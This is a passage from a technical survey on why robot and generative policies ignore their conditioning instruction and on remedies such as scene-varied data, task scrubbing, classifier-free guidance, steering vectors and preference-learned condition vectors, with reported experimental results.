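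One or two real demonstrations of the requested task can help. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports tests of π0.5 on four counterfactual tasks, with ten trials each, after training on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene. The model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the counterfactual tasks, 8 with one demonstration per task, and 22 with two.

### New scenes for the same instruction

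A policy trained on several instructions per scene can still learn a fixed movement for each instruction. If the milk always stands in the same place, the policy can learn one movement for "milk" and another for "soup", even when both are on the same table. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the instruction and change the scene so that it requires a different movement. In simulation, they mirror the positions of the objects and the recorded path of the arm, run the mirrored path, and keep it if the task succeeds. Their full method also trains on each original and its altered version in the same update.

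They tested the idea on a real arm, keeping the number of demonstrations at 400. When all 400 came from one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When the demonstrations covered four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and training on matched pairs raised this to 35. Success in familiar layouts fell from 40 of 40 trials to 37. In simulation, by contrast, increasing the original demonstrations from 25% to 100% of the dataset still left the success rate at least 34 percentage points lower with swapped objects or new instructions than on the familiar tasks.

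The benefit depends on what varies in the training data. In a version of LIBERO with altered tasks, the full method raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% when the instruction changed. In the Spatial suite, every training instruction concerns a bowl. The retrained robot learned to follow instructions that named a new destination, and it placed the bowl at the old one in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object.

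The changed scene must also look different enough from the original to show which movement is right. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because nearly identical images now came with conflicting movements. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, avoided the problem.

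### Many tasks in one scene

In RoboFollow, a robot needs the instruction from the start because the 75 training tasks start from only six kinds of scene. The scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, over four times LIBERO's average. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 episodes and tested them at four levels. An intent score measures whether the robot chose the right object, place or route at each stage, and a completion rate measures whether it finished. The table shows results for π0.5, which did best, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

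| Test | Intent score | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 90% |
| Objects moved, same instruction | 56% | 50% |
| Same layout, new combination of known words | 39% | 27% |
| Objects moved and new combination | 36% | 23% |

With an empty instruction, the intent score on the training tasks fell from 92% to 15%, so the policy had learned from the data to use the instruction. But the drop in the other rows suggests that it had largely learned each instruction as a label for a practised movement. In an extreme case, π0's intent score on tasks with spatial relations such as "to the left of" fell from 98.2% to 0% when the objects' positions changed.

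Guo and colleagues tried several repairs on a subset of 16 tasks. Doubling the demonstrations per task raised all scores but left the gap between practised and newly combined instructions at about 55 points. Using five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised the intent score from 73% to 79% when objects were moved, but left it at 32% for new combinations. They also tried a stronger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which answered 19 of 20 questions about the scenes correctly, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned π0.5. But the robot policy built on Qwen3-VL did worse than π0.5 at every level, so describing a scene correctly was not enough to act correctly in it. LangForce did not close the gap either.

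They did not test training with more varied layouts, which is the change that helped most in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### Scrubbing visual cues

Sometimes a developer cannot collect or generate more data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, try to make the scene rule harder to learn from the data at hand. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. Training improves the classifier, but it also changes the image features in whatever direction makes the classifier fail. The total loss is

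L = L_action + w × L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error, w sets its weight, and the program reverses the sign of its effect on the part of the network that processes images.

In the main test, the robots learned two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. Gerigk and colleagues then paired each instruction with the other task's angle. For these swapped pairs, the table shows how often the robot succeeded and how often it attempted the task that matched the camera angle. It also shows how often the robot succeeded on the original pairs. Each cell gives the result without scrubbing, then with it.

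| Model | Crossed success | Followed the camera angle | Familiar success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

SmolVLA had the same training data as the other models but never followed the camera angle, so the data alone do not determine which rule a model learns. A model that resists one cue can still follow another, as SmolVLA did when it mostly followed the scene in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

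Scrubbing worked least well for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept the habit almost completely. In a test on a real arm, where both the cup's colour and a towel in the background had identified the task, a SmolVLA variant went from 0% to 100% on crossed combinations, but this result comes from a single training run.

After training, the image features still contain the cue, since a new classifier could identify the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a steadier signal to learn from. They chose the weight w based on success on crossed combinations, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. A developer without such a test has no established way to choose w. All the experiments used two tasks at a time. A method that discourages reliance on visual cues also does nothing to break the instruction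 rule.

### Were the models fine-tuned too narrowly?

One could object that these tests are unfair because the habits may come from fine-tuning. Most of the models had learned from large, varied collections of robot data before researchers fine-tuned them on a few tasks in a few scenes. A broadly trained model without that last step might not have these habits.

*When Vision Overrides Language* replies that people do fine-tune such models on a handful of tasks and expect the general abilities to survive. Some evidence suggests that the abilities do survive but that habits suppress them. After fine-tuning on a real arm, π0.5 picked up a Rubik's cube that was absent from the fine-tuning data in 5 of 10 trials. In 4 of the 5 failures, it fell back on familiar behaviour.

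Zhang and colleagues found that part of the problem arises before fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.5's attention to moved objects comes from the vision-language model that also underlies π0, but π0 had already lost this attention pattern after its broad robot training. Consistent with this, π0 never reached the moved objects in the tests where π0.5 sometimes did.

A newer model still has the same fault if its fine-tuning is equally narrow. Chen and colleagues tested the released LIBERO version of GR00T-N1.7, the successor to the model that confused colours. When objects had swapped places, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in at most 2.2% of trials in any suite.

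The objection remains open for models with much broader training. Guo and colleagues note that Ai and colleagues report better instruction following for π0.7, which learned from more diverse data and richer prompts. Guo and colleagues do not rule out that broader data would close the gap in their own benchmark. To settle this, researchers would need to test one such model on the same counterfactual instructions before and after narrow fine-tuning, which none of these studies did.

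## Amplifying the condition when sampling

Better data and training losses change what a policy learns. Developers can also change how a trained model generates its output. The usual technique, guidance, compares the model's predictions with and without the request and exaggerates the difference.

### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model generates an output by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trains a single network to predict the noise both with and without the condition. In a random share of the training examples, the program replaces the condition with an empty marker. When sampling, the network makes two predictions at each step, e_c with the condition and e_u without it, and the sampler uses

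e = e_u + w (e_c − e_u).

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the condition has no effect, at w = 1 the model samples normally with the condition, and above 1 the sampler exaggerates the condition's effect.

An example with single numbers as outputs shows by how much. Suppose the outputs follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, when there is no condition, and N(2, 1) when there is one. Partway through sampling, the current value x equals a times a clean output plus b times random noise, where a² + b² = 1. The best possible noise predictions are e_u = bx and e_c = b(x − 2a). With w = 3, the guided prediction is

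bx + 3[b(x − 2a) − bx] = b(x − 6a).

This is the exact prediction for outputs that follow N(6, 1) at every noise level, so the sampler produces N(6, 1). A user whose request describes values around 2 gets values around 6. Ordinary conditional sampling would exceed 6 only about once in 30,000 outputs.

In theory, guidance should draw from a sharpened distribution, proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^w, which favours outputs that fit the request especially well. Here the sharpened distribution is also N(6, 1), so the overshoot is by design. That may be welcome when the request is for a picture of a cat, but it is an error when someone asks for a specific amount.

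### When the variances differ

The example is exact only because the two variances are equal. Outputs for many different requests usually vary more than outputs for one request. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solve a case with unequal variances. The request c follows N(0, 1), and the output is c plus independent N(0, 1) noise, so outputs have a variance of 2 without a condition and 1 for a given request.

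They compare two common samplers. DDIM starts from random noise and then follows a fixed path, while DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran give the variances for a request of 0. Solving the same equations for a request of 2 with w = 3 gives:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditional sampling | 2.0 | 1.00 |
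| Sharpened distribution | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Guided DDPM | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Guided DDIM | 4.0 | 0.25 |

Both guided samplers overshoot further than the sharpened distribution and produce less varied outputs. The gap grows with the scale. At w = 10, the sharpened distribution has a variance of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for DDPM and 0.002 for DDIM.

The difference arises because a noisy value can still turn into many clean outputs. To draw from the sharpened distribution, a sampler would need to raise each clean output's fit to the power w and then average. Guidance averages first and then raises the average to the power w. Suppose half of the clean outputs fit the request perfectly and the other half do not fit at all. With w = 3, the correct value is 0.5, but guidance uses 0.5³, or 0.125. It therefore pushes samples too hard away from points where the outcome is still uncertain.

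Bradley and Nakkiran also describe guided DDPM with very small steps as equivalent to alternating a normal conditional denoising step with a random correction towards a sharpened distribution. The correction uses a scale of 2w − 1, so setting the guidance scale w to 3 gives a correction scale of 5.

### Pushing samples to the edge

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) studies two classes of outputs that lie in separate intervals. Every output in the requested interval fits the request perfectly, so sharpening should not change the distribution within that interval. The paper proves that strong guidance nevertheless concentrates the samples near the end of the interval farthest from the other class, so most samples are extreme members of the right class.

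This happens even with perfect noise predictions. With imperfect ones, samples can end up outside the data distribution. Under strong guidance, a sample first swings beyond the edge of the data and then returns. The network had few training examples there, so its errors can keep the sample from returning. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which this happens for any nonzero error, if the guidance scale is large enough. They suggest using the largest scale at which samples do not swing out and back.

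*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis behind the first result to many dimensions and classes, and finds that samples gather at the edge only for classes on the outer surface of the data. When there are only two classes on a line, both are on the outside. A related method, classifier guidance, uses a separate network, the classifier, to recognise the requested class. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) finds that classifier guidance works by pushing samples away from the decision boundary, where the classifier is uncertain.

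### Guidance as policy improvement

Overshooting can be useful when the request is simply to do well. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply guidance to policies that generate actions by diffusion or a closely related method. Their target policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × f(A(s, a))^w,

where π₀ is the policy that produced the data and A is the action's advantage over the average in that state. If f never decreases as the advantage rises, the new policy is at least as good as π₀ for any w of 0 or more. The proof assumes correct advantages and exact sampling.

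When f is the probability of success, setting w = 1 gives success conditioning. In Russo's two-armed bandit, success conditioning raised the better arm's share from 50% to only 50.5%. Setting w = 3 would raise it to 51.5%, and reaching 95% would require a w of about 148.

Frans and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated goal-reaching tasks, where the condition is the state to reach. During training, they replaced the goal with an empty marker 10% of the time. Compared with the same kind of policy at w = 1, the success rate at w = 3 was higher on 17 tasks, the same on four and lower on three. The average rose from 16.6% to 22.2%, and success in one giant maze rose from 4% to 30%. In a two-level version, where one policy chooses intermediate goals for another, guidance raised success from 23% to 64% in a maze for a simulated humanoid but lowered it from 75% to 57% in a simpler maze.

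In other experiments, they labelled each action only by whether its advantage was at least 0. Here f is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing and, in theory, the scale should not matter. In practice, changing the scale could still improve performance. The analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues suggests this may be because the labels divide the actions into two groups that do not overlap, and guidance pushes the policy towards the good actions that differ most from the bad ones. If so, the gain depends on where the best actions happen to lie.

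Developers can train one network and then try many guidance scales, whereas other methods need a new training run for each setting. However, these experiments measure success, not whether a policy delivers a requested amount. In the Decision Diffuser, which also uses guidance, the achieved return did not rise smoothly with the requested return, but the published curve does not separate the effect of guidance from that of the data.

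### Steering a fixed policy by hand

Guidance can also add a request that the policy never received in training. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) let a user click on an object, sketch a path, or push the robot's arm. For clicks and sketches, the program calculates the distance between the planned movement and the user's input. In its simplest form, guidance adds a term to each denoising step to reduce this distance, without changing the trained network.

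Doing what the user indicated can conflict with carrying out a workable movement. In a simulated block-stacking task, the robot chose the intended block in 86% of trials when guidance was active throughout, but it completed a pick or placement in only 15%. When the program switched guidance off for the last 50 of 100 denoising steps, the robot chose the intended block in 83% of trials and completed a pick or placement in 84%. The early steps settle the general direction of the movement, and the late steps restore the details that make it work.

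Wang and colleagues argue that simple guidance, which adds the user's term to the network's prediction, also has the weakness of approximating a sum of two distributions, one for movements that match the input and one for movements the policy has learned. A sum can favour a movement that only one distribution supports, whereas a product requires support from both. To approximate the product, they repeatedly remove noise and add it back at each noise level before moving to the next.

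In a simulated maze, users' sketches sometimes ran through walls. Without steering, the closest path was 0.27 units from the sketch on average, and 1% of paths hit a wall. Simple guidance reduced the distance to 0.11 but raised collisions to 6%. Repeated denoising reduced it to 0.10 and kept collisions at 1%.

The next test used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The policy had learned from 120 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave or a sink. A user watched the robot begin one skill and then tried to switch it to another.

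| Method | Chose the intended skill | Carried out a workable skill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Simple guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Repeated denoising | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm gave the user the most influence, but the policy often could not continue from the new position. Repeated denoising worked best overall, but it needs more computation and still failed to achieve both in 45% of trials.

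Newer systems balance the user's input against the policy in other ways. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns sparse user input into a draft movement, adds noise to it, and has the policy refine it. The developer chooses the denoising step where refinement starts, which determines how much of the draft survives. For policies that produce actions as a sequence of tokens, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts tokens derived from the user's input, and the policy generates the rest.

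A simpler option is to generate many movements and pick the one closest to the user's input. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that such methods assume the policy can already generate a suitable action and only selects the wrong one. In the maze, picking the best of 32 paths reduced the diffusion policy's distance to the input from 0.27 to 0.16. For a second policy, whose paths were all similar, the distance stayed at 0.26.

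### Exaggerating a robot's instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* applies guidance to robots that do a familiar task instead of the requested one. Its method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, predicts one movement with the instruction and another from the camera images alone, then combines them:

a = a_u + w (a_c − a_u).

Suppose the familiar object is 10 cm from the requested one. Without an instruction, the arm would go to the familiar object. If the instruction moves the arm's endpoint 4 cm towards the requested object, a scale of 2.5 would bring the arm to it. But if the instruction moves the endpoint by only 0.2 cm, the scale has to be 50, which also multiplies any error in the estimated difference by 50. Scaling can't help if the instruction doesn't move the endpoint at all.

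The method combines finished movements, whereas ordinary guidance combines noise predictions. It therefore also works with models that do not use diffusion, but no later denoising step can correct an exaggerated movement.

The paper tests two ways to obtain the prediction without an instruction. The training-free version deletes the instruction from the robot model's input, and the other trains a separate vision-only model. The table shows average success on LIBERO-CF, which tests new instructions in familiar scenes. Each cell lists the result without guidance, with the training-free version, and with the vision-only model.

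| Model | Finished requested task | Finished old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 0.9% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 76.3% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 27.6% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 16.8% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 43.5% → 36.2% |

Guidance with a vision-only model nearly halved how often OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task, but raised its success rate on the requested one by less than two percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT also received the strongest amplification, with a scale of 3 compared with 1.5 for the other two models. Guidance can therefore suppress a learned behaviour without producing the requested one. It helped π0.5 more, probably because that model already responded to the instruction to some extent and could carry out more of the requested tasks.

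Real demonstrations can supply the missing signal. The paper's real-arm tests with one or two extra demonstrations per counterfactual task also included guidance:

| Demonstrations per counterfactual task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no such demonstrations, all eight successes under guidance came from one task, the only one the robot could sometimes do without guidance. Guidance helped much more when there was a single demonstration per task.

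Randomly deleting instructions during fine-tuning, the usual way to train a model for guidance, backfired with π0.5. In one suite, the model trained this way succeeded in 3.7% of trials with guidance, compared with 24.4% for the normal model without guidance. It finished the old task in 86.5% of trials. The paper concludes that deleting instructions weakened the model's use of language. In scenes where the image already predicts the task, the deletions gave the model extra practice at working without the instruction.

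Both versions increase the time needed to generate a movement from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the vision-only model nearly doubles memory use.

### Steering vectors in language models

A similar idea changes the inside of a language model instead of its output. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers updates in turn. To build a steering vector, a developer collects responses with and without some trait, such as formality, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. During generation, the program adds this vector v to the activations h at one layer:

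h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value steers away from the trait. Guidance recalculates the difference between its two predictions for every input and step, but an ordinary steering vector stays the same for every prompt. The vector may therefore work better for the kind of text it was derived from than for the text the user wants.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that best expressed the trait while keeping the text coherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least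 effective. The successful traits tend to affect the whole response and to be common in language models' writing anyway, whereas rhyme depends on particular words at the ends of lines. Some traits, such as emoji use, worked well in only one of the models.

The vectors came from answers to short general questions. When Subbiah and colleagues used them to write emails and summaries, many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and section headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because a different language model judged the emails and summaries on a different scale.

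A user often wants several traits at once, but combining vectors weakened each trait. With two vectors, average expression fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and method. One method rescales all vectors to the same length and averages them. On Qwen, its better setting scored 56 for expression and 76 for coherence, while adding the vectors at separate layers scored 50 and 41.

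With four vectors, most methods showed no sign of the requested traits. Dilution explains some of this for the averaging method, since each vector's share of the total strength falls from a half with two vectors to a quarter with four. The text also became more coherent with more vectors, as one would expect if each had less effect. A higher total strength might restore the traits, but developers would have to tune it again for each number of vectors.

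### Unwanted changes and instability

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) looks for the strongest steering that leaves a model's other abilities nearly intact. The study steers seven behaviours up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect on multiple-choice answers without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit. Raj then used new questions to check both the effect and the limit.

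When the loss was limited to 1 percentage point, no steering was the best permitted choice in 32 cases, and 9 of the other 24 passed both checks. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. The results under the stricter limit may look worse than they are, because tests with about 1,500 questions cannot reliably rule out a loss of 1 point. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviours, so the effects of steering did depend on the traits.

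At the 3-point limit, accuracy also fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the three tests. This test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

Multiple-choice results also did not always hold for free text. Raj had a language model score written responses from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours, without indicating which came from a steered model. One of the three behaviours was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

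| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only trait that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering away from hallucination (inventing facts) slightly increased it. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics or language research and tested each on the other subject. When a vector had a clear effect on its own subject, typically a little under half of that effect carried over to the other.

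Steering sometimes made the text unstable too. There were three responses to each prompt, one for each column in the table. In 12 of the 288 sets of three, at least one response had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering away from refusal and five when steering towards hallucination.

A user could simply ask for the trait in the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts. They plotted how clearly the text expressed each concept against an average of eleven side effects, such as lost accuracy, poorer fluency and weaker safety. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The average weights all eleven side effects equally, so a user who cares about only one might rank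 the methods differently.

Side effects also tended to grow when prompts were in an unfamiliar language. On the smaller model, Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For a vector made from average differences, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, so measuring only that gain would not have shown the side effects growing. The loss in how well responses addressed the user's instruction rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

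## Conditions learned from human comparisons

Guidance and steering vectors amplify a request that a model can already represent. Many preferences have no ready-made condition, so a program has to learn one from people's comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into a single score, which fails when the same behaviour is good for one purpose and bad for another. Yu and colleagues give the example of fast movement, which is good in running and bad in yoga. Suppose people compare a fast clip with a slow one, half the time for running and half for yoga. The fast clip wins half the comparisons, so both clips get the same score, and a request for a high score has no effect on speed.

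A separate score for each task would avoid this conflict, so the example is only an argument against sharing one score across tasks. In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a single number may lose trajectory information that the policy needs, even within one task. Both papers therefore use a learned vector as the condition.

### How CAMP learns its vectors

CAMP, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses two kinds of comparison. Within a task, it ranks trajectories by return. Between tasks, it ranks any trajectory from the target task above any trajectory from another task. A low-return running trajectory therefore ranks above a high-return yoga trajectory when the target is running, and below it when the target is yoga.

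An encoder network turns each trajectory segment into a bell-shaped distribution over vectors with 16 entries. Each task also has a learned "optimal" distribution, which represents a trajectory better than any in the data. Two losses pull preferred trajectories towards this optimum and push rejected ones away. The triplet loss is

max(d₊ − d₋ + δ, 0),

where d₊ and d₋ are the distances of the preferred and rejected trajectories from the optimum, and δ is a margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 2 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5. The loss reaches 0 once the rejected trajectory is at least 1 unit farther away than the preferred one.

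The other loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL(preferred ‖ optimal) + 1 / KL(rejected ‖ optimal).

For two bell curves with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. If the preferred trajectory is 1 unit from the optimum and the rejected one is 2 units away, the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Moving the rejected trajectory to 4 units away reduces the second term to 0.125. That term keeps shrinking with distance but never reaches 0, so this loss alone can push rejected trajectories outwards without limit. Yu and colleagues added the triplet loss to stabilise training. They also update the encoder and the optimal vectors in turn, because updating both at once was unstable and led to a trivial solution.

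A diffusion planner then learns to generate recorded trajectories from their vectors. At run time, the user only chooses the task. The program gives the planner that task's optimal vector and the current state, and the planner generates the next 20 or 100 states. An inverse dynamics model turns these states into actions, as in the Decision Diffuser.

### The information term

The planner might still ignore the vector, so Yu and colleagues add a reward for mutual information between the vector w and the generated trajectory τ₀. Training maximises

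log p(τ₀) + ζ · I(τ₀; w),

where ζ sets the weight of the added term. Calculating this information directly would require generating trajectories throughout training, with 200 denoising steps for each. Yu and colleagues instead use τₖ, a trajectory after k steps of added noise. Noise cannot add information about the vector, so

I(τ₀; w) ≥ I(τₖ; w).

Suppose a trajectory is a single number, +1 for running and −1 for yoga, and the two are equally common. The clean number gives 1 bit of information about the task. Mixed with an equal amount of noise, it gives about 0.49 bits, and pure noise gives none. The information in the noised trajectory is therefore a lower bound on the information in the clean one, and raising it raises that bound.

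A further network, the predictor q, estimates the bound by guessing the vector from the noised trajectory:

I(τₖ; w) ≥ H(w) + average of log₂ q(w | τₖ).

If each trajectory is paired with its own vector, and the predictor gives the correct one of two equally common vectors a probability of 0.9, the lower bound on mutual information is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85 bits. The derivation in the paper instead averages over vectors and trajectories drawn independently. The same predictor then gives 1 + ½ log₂ 0.9 + ½ log₂ 0.1, or −0.74 bits, while one that always assigns each vector a probability of 0.5 gives 0, the highest possible value. The printed formula is still a valid bound, because mutual information is never negative, but it is useless because the predictor that maximizes it ignores the trajectory. The program used in the experiments may pair them correctly.

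The noised trajectories also come from the dataset, not the planner, so the information in them does not depend on how well the planner follows its condition. The term can influence the planner only because the predictor takes the planner's noise predictions as input. That influence could still strengthen the link between the vector and the output, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

### CAMP's scores

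Yu and colleagues tested CAMP on D4RL, the collection of simulated robot data. They compared it with methods that learn from comparisons and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that had access to the true rewards.

| Method | Learns from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Recorded actions | 50.4 |
| OPPO, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Comparisons | 59.2 |
| Preference Transformer (learns a reward, then applies IQL) | Comparisons | 65.7 |
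| CAMP | Comparisons | 71.6 |
| OPPO, as originally reported | Comparisons | 79.7 |
| IQL | True rewards | 81.6 |

OPPO, the method from *Beyond Reward*, is the forerunner of CAMP. Whether CAMP improves on it depends on which OPPO results one accepts. When Yu and colleagues reran OPPO using its official code and default settings, it scored 29.7 on one Hopper dataset, compared with the original 88.9. They suspect that OPPO is sensitive to random seeds.

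The multi-task tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. For each of ten tasks, the near-optimal data contain the full training history of a reinforcement-learning agent, and the sub-optimal data contain only the first half. The table shows success rates.

| Method | Ten tasks, near-optimal data | Ten tasks, sub-optimal data | Five new tasks |
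|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a task number | 62.2% | 32.0% | 12.8% |
| IQL with a task number and true rewards | 65.7% | 56.7% | 23.0% |
| MTDiff (diffusion with true rewards and sample demonstrations) | 76.7% | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| CAMP | 68.9% | 56.2% | 35.8% |

Some of the paper's averages do not match its individual results. For the new tasks, the mismatched averages are those of the three other methods (12.4%, 19.9% and 17.8%), so the table uses averages recalculated from the five individual results. This reduces CAMP's lead over MTDiff from 18 points to 10, and 8 of those 10 points come from a single task, pressing a handle. On near-optimal data, CAMP's ten results average 63.9%, not the reported 68.9%, and the lower figure would put CAMP below IQL. This may be due to a misprint, since the figures would agree if one of the two tasks listed at 32% should be 82%.

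The five tasks were new only to the diffusion planner, because CAMP learned an optimal vector for each one from comparisons of trajectories on that task. The result still suggests that a fixed planner can respond usefully to a vector it was not trained on.

### Does the vector control the behaviour?

In these experiments, a program rather than a person labeled one trajectory in each pair as preferred, based on which had the higher return or came from the target task. This practice is still common. For example, *RoDiF* (2026) generates its "human preference" labels with a pairing rule and inverts some of them to imitate mistakes. Scripted labels are useful for testing an algorithm, but they leave out the disagreement and vagueness that motivate the use of comparisons.

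Yu and colleagues plot a response curve for the Decision Diffuser but not for CAMP, which has only one optimal vector per task to request. To show that CAMP's trajectories match the condition, they use a two-dimensional plot in which the generated trajectories lie near the optimal vectors. The same encoder produced the vectors and places the trajectories in the plot, so the two could lie close together even if a person would judge the behaviour differently.

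Success on Meta-World is only indirect evidence, because each task has its own kind of state, which may be enough to identify the task without the vector. The effect of removing the information term is more informative:

| Data | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, ten tasks | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Walker, medium-expert | 79.9 | 104.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 56.5 | 60.5 |
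| Hopper, medium-expert | 93.8 | 108.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 94.4 | 95.0 |

The term made a large difference only on two datasets that mix two levels of skill. Yu and colleagues suggest that the condition matters less on the other datasets, where imitating the data already works fairly well or the learned trajectories depend only weakly on the condition. Without the term, the Walker score varied by 22.6 points between training runs, so a few bad runs may account for much of the gain on Walker. Yu and colleagues set the term's weight separately for different datasets, from 0.01 to 1.

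Yu and colleagues' other tests support using a vector, though not necessarily a large one. Performance on the ten tasks fell when the vector had one entry and when it had 64. Training on more tasks raised the success rate on a set of up to five tasks, from 0% with three training tasks to 4% with five and 51% with ten. They attribute this to the larger supply of rejected examples from other tasks.

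### Three requests to OPPO

Kang and colleagues did test how behaviour changes with the vector in OPPO, which also learns an optimal vector with a triplet loss but uses a transformer policy that predicts actions one at a time. They ran OPPO with the optimal vector and with the vectors of the highest-return and lowest-return trajectories in the data. The average scores over nine datasets were 79.7, 64.7 and 49.9, respectively, which is the expected order.

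The request changed the scores most where the recordings varied most in skill. On Walker's medium-replay data, the scores for the three requests were 71.7, 55.7 and 6.8. On HalfCheetah's medium data, they were 43.4, 42.5 and 42.4, so the request made almost no difference. On Walker's medium data, the lowest-return vector scored higher than the highest-return one, but the results varied too much between runs for this to mean much.

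A policy's scores can follow the order of the conditions without matching the return each condition represents. When conditioned on the lowest-return vector, the policy scored 79.1 on Hopper's medium-expert data. Half of those data come from the much weaker medium policy, so the trajectory that the vector represents must have scored far lower than 79.1.

Kang and colleagues also tested human comparisons, which an earlier project had collected from people familiar with robotic tasks. On four Hopper and Walker datasets, OPPO averaged 95.6 with these labels and 93.4 with scripted ones. A learned reward function scored 83.7 with the human labels. These results suggest that scripted labels are a fair substitute when people are judging progress on a simple task. They do not cover preferences that vary between people. The exact figures are also uncertain, because Yu and colleagues failed to reproduce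 OPPO's scores with scripted labels.

### Asking for a degree of a named quality

CAMP's users can choose a task but not a degree. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, let users set the strength of named attributes from 0 to 1. For a simulated walking robot, the attributes are speed, torso height, stride length, preference for one leg, and "humanness", meaning how much the robot moves like a person. The method has four stages:

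1. A hundred crowdworkers watched pairs of three-second clips and judged which clip showed more of each attribute. They provided 4,000 labels for each of three robots.
2. A network learned a Bradley–Terry score for each attribute. The program rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the data became 0 and the highest became 1.
3. The program scored all the recorded segments, and a diffusion planner learned to generate segments from their scores. Training hid some attributes at random so that users could later leave them open.
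4. At run time, the planner generates several plans, and the scoring network selects the one closest to the request. The robot carries out the first step and plans again.

The planner needs a separate marker for attributes that the user leaves open, because a strength of 0 already means as little of the attribute as possible. The scale is also relative, so a speed of 0.5 means halfway between the lowest and highest learned scores, which may not be half the top speed.

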